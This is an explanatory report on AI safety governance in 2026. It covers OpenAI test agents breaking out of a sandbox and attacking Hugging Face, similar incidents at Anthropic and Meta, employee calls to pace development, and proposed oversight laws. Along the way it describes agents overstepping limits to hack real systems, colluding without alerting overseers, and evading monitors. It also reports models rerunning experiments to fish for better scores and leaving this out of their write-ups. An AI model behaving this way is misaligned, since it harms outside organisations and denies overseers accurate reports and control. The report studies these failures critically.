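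The cooperation matters because companies often judge how dangerous a model is by testing one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some milestones that a similarly capable agent probably could not have reached alone. As the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents in contact with the group quickly joined in. A few agents elsewhere in the records refused to take part, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

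Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a way to measure that distance, so the remark is best read as an expression of an expert's alarm. More specifically, Cotra forecast that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could make later models harder to oversee, though it would not itself be a takeover.

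Developers can now measure some of what they failed to foresee. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI can use the test to check whether its next model is better or worse, though it acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

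### How the attack became public

Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and announced the breach on July 16. The programmer Simon Willison noted in his summary of the case that the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident."

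OpenAI had missed several chances to discover the problem sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the security team cleaned up a compromised system and let testing resume without understanding how far the agents had gone. The people leading that response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

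Much of what the public knows about the attack depends on OpenAI's decision to invite investigators, which no general law required. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report apart from the general terms of the investigation. The investigators said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

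The limits on what they could investigate were more serious. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. They also relied heavily on AI to read the records, which sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but it is not enough to determine whether OpenAI had been careless. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, which outsiders could use to help judge how hard it had pushed them.

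### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems. Meta then confirmed a case of its own. All three companies had been testing models' hacking skills, but only OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment.

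| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Internet access | The agents broke out | A setup error left it open | A setup error left it open |
| Main targets | Hugging Face and OpenAI itself | Three organizations | One unnamed organization |
| Most serious known effect outside the company | Control of at least one Hugging Face server | Access to a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's data | Changes to the organization's internal systems |
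| How the public learned | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI came forward five days later | Anthropic announced it | A news report, which Meta confirmed |

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so at first Claude had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped. Anthropic found this pattern somewhat encouraging, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

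The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company did not find it until July 24. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations three days later, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these attacks might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

Mann revealed Meta's case in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, was involved in both the Anthropic and Meta tests, so one contractor's mistakes can affect several developers at once. In a letter to Meta on August 7, the office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (U.S. Senate, 2026) questioned how the company authorized tests with weakened safeguards and watched for unusual behavior.

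Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI disputed parts of the Reuters report that article drew on, but did not say which. It later said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Anthropic's announcement covers its contacts with Irregular and the affected organizations but mentions no report to a government agency. In the April case, the longest delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew of the incident.

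### A warning shot or a badly run test?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It concluded that, without proper safeguards, agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody had directed. Sam Altman said it was the "first security incident that I have felt very viscerally," according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

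Dario Amodei went further in September. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a group like this could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Amodei used the forecast to argue for slowing the whole industry. The forecast period ends between March and September 2027, but because the forecast is about what agents could do, it could be correct even if no takeover has happened by then.

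Others mainly blamed poor security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported fierce criticism of AI companies' security practices, and much of it was fair. OpenAI had told its models to hack, removed safeguards and given them tasks that might have no solution. Its monitors could have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not using them on these tests. Anthropic initially described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

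Poor security explains how the agents could attack outsiders, but not why so many continued after recognizing that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of that explanation, in which the company deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to break out and attack other systems, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a scorer. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The paper also acknowledges alignment problems in the company's own incidents, in which models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

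The test was artificial, but developers will keep running tests like it because they need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. Criminals may also run models without safeguards. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* reports a warning from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI that an open-weight model as capable as OpenAI's internal one would eventually be widely available without guardrails. OpenAI measured a hundredfold improvement with ChatGPT's normal setup, but that would not help against someone who ran a model without that setup.

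### What the companies changed

OpenAI immediately halted research uses of its frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, and restarted each use once it had secured it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In late August, OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned training run and using smaller runs to look for evidence that the models would behave well.

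OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes much wider monitoring of agents during training and tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. This is a large ongoing expense, and OpenAI will be under pressure to reduce it as competition increases.

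OpenAI also paused development because it had found that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

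OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its newest models and put the larger run on hold, a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter would have been. That makes its concern more believable. But the company chose what to stop and when to restart, and because it can rewrite its own policy, the policy is a weak guarantee that it will pause again. Anthropic also once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

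Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some work. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to confirm that a closed environment is really closed, watch each test as it runs, and check that the tasks are possible.

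### What reporting laws would have required

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. The law also requires reports when a model deceives its developer under certain conditions, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the attack met all of them. Laws in New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way.

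KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They wrote in July, before outsiders knew about the agents' attempts at concealment. Those attempts strengthen the case for deception, although the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The exception also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether a breach that injured nobody shows such a risk, but OpenAI's own talk of possible "loss-of-control incidents" makes that easier to argue.

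Even if the law applied, the state would have received little more than a date and a short summary, and the public might have received nothing. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role the day after it linked them to the attack, well within California's 15-day deadline. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the company did not know what its agents were doing during the crucial week.

A law that covered escapes even when they harmed nobody might have made more difference. If such a law had given OpenAI 15 days to report the unauthorized internet access that its staff saw in late May, regulators would have heard about it by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognize that the episode was serious enough to report.

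Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behavior, dangerous new abilities and security failures, including in models used only internally. Regulators could demand further details, such as how long an attack went unnoticed and whether there had been earlier signs. To limit the burden, companies could report less urgent incidents periodically and keep trade secrets confidential. The law would also need to set minimum standards for testing, or companies could avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

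On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary accord calling for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

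When reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses an incident can end up worse off than one that keeps quiet. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Those are reasonable responses to a serious breach, but they also give companies a reason not to disclose breaches that the victims haven't noticed. A general duty to report would at least apply the same rule to companies that look for such incidents and companies that hide them.

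## AI company employees ask for the means to slow development

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development.

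The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research that produces better ones, and that capabilities would then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories did not ask for a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement could attract people who thought it was not yet time to slow down and might never be.

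### Who signed, and why

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao), along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after complaining about its priorities, signed as an Anthropic employee. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 names by August 2, including Ilya Sutskever's. On the first day, Mowshowitz quoted a count that put the share of staff who had signed at about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind; xAI was absent.

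Their reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto of California's SB 1047 and now worked at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop to development. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

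Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer people. The 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, named the danger but proposed no remedy.

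Most of these people risked little by signing, since they were hardly defying their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is valuable as evidence because the chief scientists of competing companies, who can see models that the public cannot, agreed that automated research might get out of control.

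### How much AI research AI already does

With recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems could arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to find its flaws. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60 percent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The companies have published figures on their progress toward this. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September. Ifeng's *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026, in Chinese) covers a later Anthropic measurement, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) covers OpenAI's November update.

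| Company | What it measured | Result | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Some code matters far more than the rest |
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Claude did the rating |
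| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days | An agent can spend hours on a dead end |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help, November 2026 | 46% | Agents still fail 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind |

To get the 26 percent figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. No category reached full autonomy. Using one Claude model to judge another's work could bias the ratings, but the February ratings presumably had the same bias, so the increase since then is more convincing than the 26 percent figure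 itself.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. The project now takes 8 days of AI work and 20 days of human work, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the human work would still take 20 days, so the project could go at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

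The speed of progress therefore depends heavily on the work people still do, especially choosing which ideas to pursue. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of its agents' output. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion 64 percent of the time in April, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

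### A test of invention

Epoch AI directly tested whether models could make a discovery of their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a task that human researchers had recently solved by inventing a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of specialized chip time to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

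GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods from memory. On a more generous reading, it achieved 35 percent, but its technique also made training much slower. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them.

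Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These results are good evidence that the models on sale in the summer of 2026 could not replace a research team. Anthropic answers such objections by arguing that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which need more patience than genius. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything remarkable. The tests also cover only three research problems, and the companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. An unreleased version of Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis,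 which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. The proof took invention, but a mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, while testing a new training technique requires expensive experiments.

A model that cannot invent much will not cause runaway progress, but if a company lets it run experiments, inflated results may give the company false beliefs about its next model.

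### Why no company slows down alone

In its June report, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause. It thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. Suspicion is understandable, because a promise that depends on every rival acting too doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until they agree. But the condition also makes sense. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would change who was in the lead without giving the world much more time.

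A simple game illustrates the problem. Two companies each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers are invented and represent how well each company does, counting both profit and safety.

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

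Now suppose the companies agree to pace, and an inspector catches a company that races with probability q. A company that gets caught loses 2. If its rival paces, racing yields 4 − 2q on average, which is less than the 3 from pacing when q is above one half. If its rival races, racing yields 2 − 2q, which is less than the 1 from pacing when q is above one half. Pacing is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the inspector is more likely than not to catch a company that races. A penalty of 4 would lower the necessary chance to one quarter.

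Inspectors need to catch secret training runs quickly, though they do not need to be perfect. If they have a 20 percent chance of catching one each month, they have about a 49 percent chance of catching it within three months and 59 percent within four. They will be too slow if AI research speeds up so much that three months is enough to win a decisive lead.

Deterrence also depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone. If that gain were 10 instead of 4, a penalty of 2 would not deter a company even if it were certain to be caught. Recursive self-improvement might make the gain that large, since a company that kept going while others paused could end up permanently ahead.

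On the other hand, some companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5. A would then prefer to pace if it expected B to pace, and would race only if it feared that B was racing. Knowing what the other company believes could then solve much of the problem without penalties. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason like this for signing, saying he wanted to "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

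### What inspectors would have to watch

In its June report, Anthropic compared controlling the pace of AI development with nuclear arms control and concluded that AI would be much harder to monitor. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips that also have ordinary uses. The parties to an agreement would also have to decide in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

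OpenAI's restriction of work on Astra in August unintentionally provided some evidence on what to monitor. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. An inspector who watched only Astra would have seen a large slowdown, even though the total amount of reinforcement learning hardly changed.

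A pacing agreement would therefore need to cover a company's total computing power and how the company uses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it. These figures would be a useful start, but a company could falsify them unless outsiders had access to the underlying records.

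### Competition law and China

Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because such deals usually hurt customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat them as a cartel even if they acted out of fear. Geoff Penington, who signed the statement at OpenAI, warned that a coordinated slowdown would bring antitrust problems. Schulman hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Joint research on how to verify training runs would probably carry little legal risk, but an agreement on whose run to delay would carry far more.

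A government limit would avoid most of this difficulty, which helps explain why the signatories addressed the US government. It could still harm competition, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the lead of whoever is ahead.

American law cannot bind Chinese companies, and US companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Axios noted that open-weight models were already closing the gap, and developers outside an agreement could keep building on them. Four days before the pacing statement, Microsoft and many other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, arguing that relying on a few closed models would put critical technology in too few hands. OpenAI later signed the letter too. The letter and the pacing statement are compatible, but negotiators of any pacing agreement would have to decide what to do about open-weight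 models, which nobody can recall after release.

Ball thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But no authority above them could impose a penalty, so each could only threaten to start racing again. If they played the game above every year, and both raced forever once either had cheated, a country that cheated would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year. Any government that cares about the next few years would therefore lose by cheating. But the threat works only if the other country can still catch up. It would deter little if one year of secret progress could bring a permanent lead. Faster AI self-improvement would therefore make an agreement both more useful and harder to keep.

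### Doubts about the strongest internal models

In November, four months after the statement, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Axios about doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic over releasing the strongest models. They said these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others went beyond the statement's request for tools to slow development and wanted to stop training new models.

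The sources blamed two developments. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety controls. Some models also hide their reasoning from human monitors or give them a false "cover story." One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

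Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that staff were worried. OpenAI replied by pointing to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

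Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but very few for companies with roughly 16,000 employees between them, and some of the sources for the internal debates were outside the two companies. Readers cannot tell how many sources had worked with the models themselves, how many were repeating colleagues' accounts, or which company each complaint concerned. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to call a reporter. The story is therefore strong evidence of a serious dispute but weak evidence of how many employees are on each side.

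Statements from named people and companies make the employees' fears more plausible, but they do not establish that any particular model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly quoted Amodei's warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe."

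### Models that never reach customers

Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only what the models produce, such as products for science or business. This would deny criminals direct access to the models. It would also exempt the models from any rule that applies only on release.

A law that requires safety tests before release would never apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and gives it to its own researchers. By June the model has written much of the code for its successor, and the company retires it without releasing it. In those five months, the model could have broken into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's internal prototype did in July, passed a hidden flaw on to its successor, or been stolen. The company might test the successor before release, but by then it would have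 relied on the first model's work for months.

Lawmakers could make the rule apply earlier. It could take effect at the start of any training run above a certain size, though size is a crude measure of risk. It could instead take effect when a company first lets a model act on its internal systems. This is closer to the real risk, but staff may start using a model gradually while it is still in training, so the law would have to define use. Or the rule could require outside review once AI leads a certain share of a company's research. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent shows that a company can attempt such a measurement. But if crossing the threshold brought delays, companies would have a reason to understate their models' contributions, so someone else would need to do the rating.

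Regulators would also need to know whether a company's own supervision works. In August, Anthropic's automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system, which examines what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 records a week, and people review only the 50 or so that it ranks as most urgent. Those numbers may be adequate, but no one can tell from them how many dangerous actions both systems missed. An inspector could find out more by secretly planting violations and counting how many the monitors caught.

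## Company leaders ask for binding limits

The employees who signed the July statement wanted a way to slow AI development in case that became necessary. By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted Congress to make companies wait before using a powerful new model to build the next one. OpenAI wanted companies to agree on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. The Trump administration preferred to let the industry police itself, and one of its advisers dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture.

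### Amodei's September plan

Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Anthropic published a policy framework with the essay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

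In September he argued that testing was not enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had changed his mind, and so had AI's much faster progress since roughly the summer, which came mainly from models doing more of the work of building models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

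Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
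3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The evaluators matter most, because nobody can enforce the other steps without knowing what happens inside the companies. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff, which offers a precedent. Anthropic already publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line as the most revealing in the essay.

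Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The other two steps depended on other people. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because of antitrust law.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed with the essay within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

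### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump brought the companies together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

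1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

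This is a sensible design. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, which is the sort of gap the second and third layers might find. The board committee is there in case executives ignore what their staff tell them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

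But none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. The accord also has no legal force, so if a company's board ignored its auditor, no regulator would gain new power to step in. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

People at the White House disagreed about whether more should follow the accord. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

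In September the administration went beyond self-policing and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Senate negotiators were working on their draft, which would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. On December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement." Neither Anthropic's June framework nor any similar proposal had become law.

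The next Congress may be more receptive because Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh (2026) noted in an *AI* newsletter on Amodei's second essay. Trump would still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

### Five principles and a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. The proposal would rely on a statute instead of agreements between companies.

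He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and he thought companies could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever ceased to believe that.

The speed limit was his newest idea. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one. During that time, evaluators could look for flaws that the model might otherwise pass on to its successor.

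Suppose each new model halves the time needed to build its successor, starting from 120 days. The table shows how long each step would take with no wait, a 14-day wait and a 75-day wait (the middle of Amodei's range).

| Step | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| From model 1 to model 2 | 120 days | 134 days | 195 days |
| From model 2 to model 3 | 60 days | 74 days | 135 days |
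| From model 3 to model 4 | 30 days | 44 days | 105 days |
| From model 4 to model 5 | 15 days | 29 days | 90 days |
| Total | 225 days | 281 days | 525 days |

The 75-day wait makes the first step about 60 percent longer but the last one six times as long. The burden would be fairly mild while progress is slow but would become heavy if progress accelerated out of control, which is when people would most need the time. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because a company's staff and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

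A company might also find ways around the rule. It could release ten small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the one before. It could let a model help with research while still training it, so that the rule's time period had not yet begun. It could also describe almost any project as safety research, since software that speeds up experiments can help make models both safer and more capable. Lawmakers would need to define each of these terms, and evaluators inside the company would need to check whether it was following them.

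### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each new threshold.

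Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding. This is a deeper worry than Amodei's, whose plan mainly buys time to build and test models properly because he thinks careful work can make the risks very small. If Altman and Brockman are right, careful work on alignment is not enough, because people who cannot understand what a system is doing cannot correct it, even if it is aligned.

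OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that has finished only pre-training assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options; if it always gives one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

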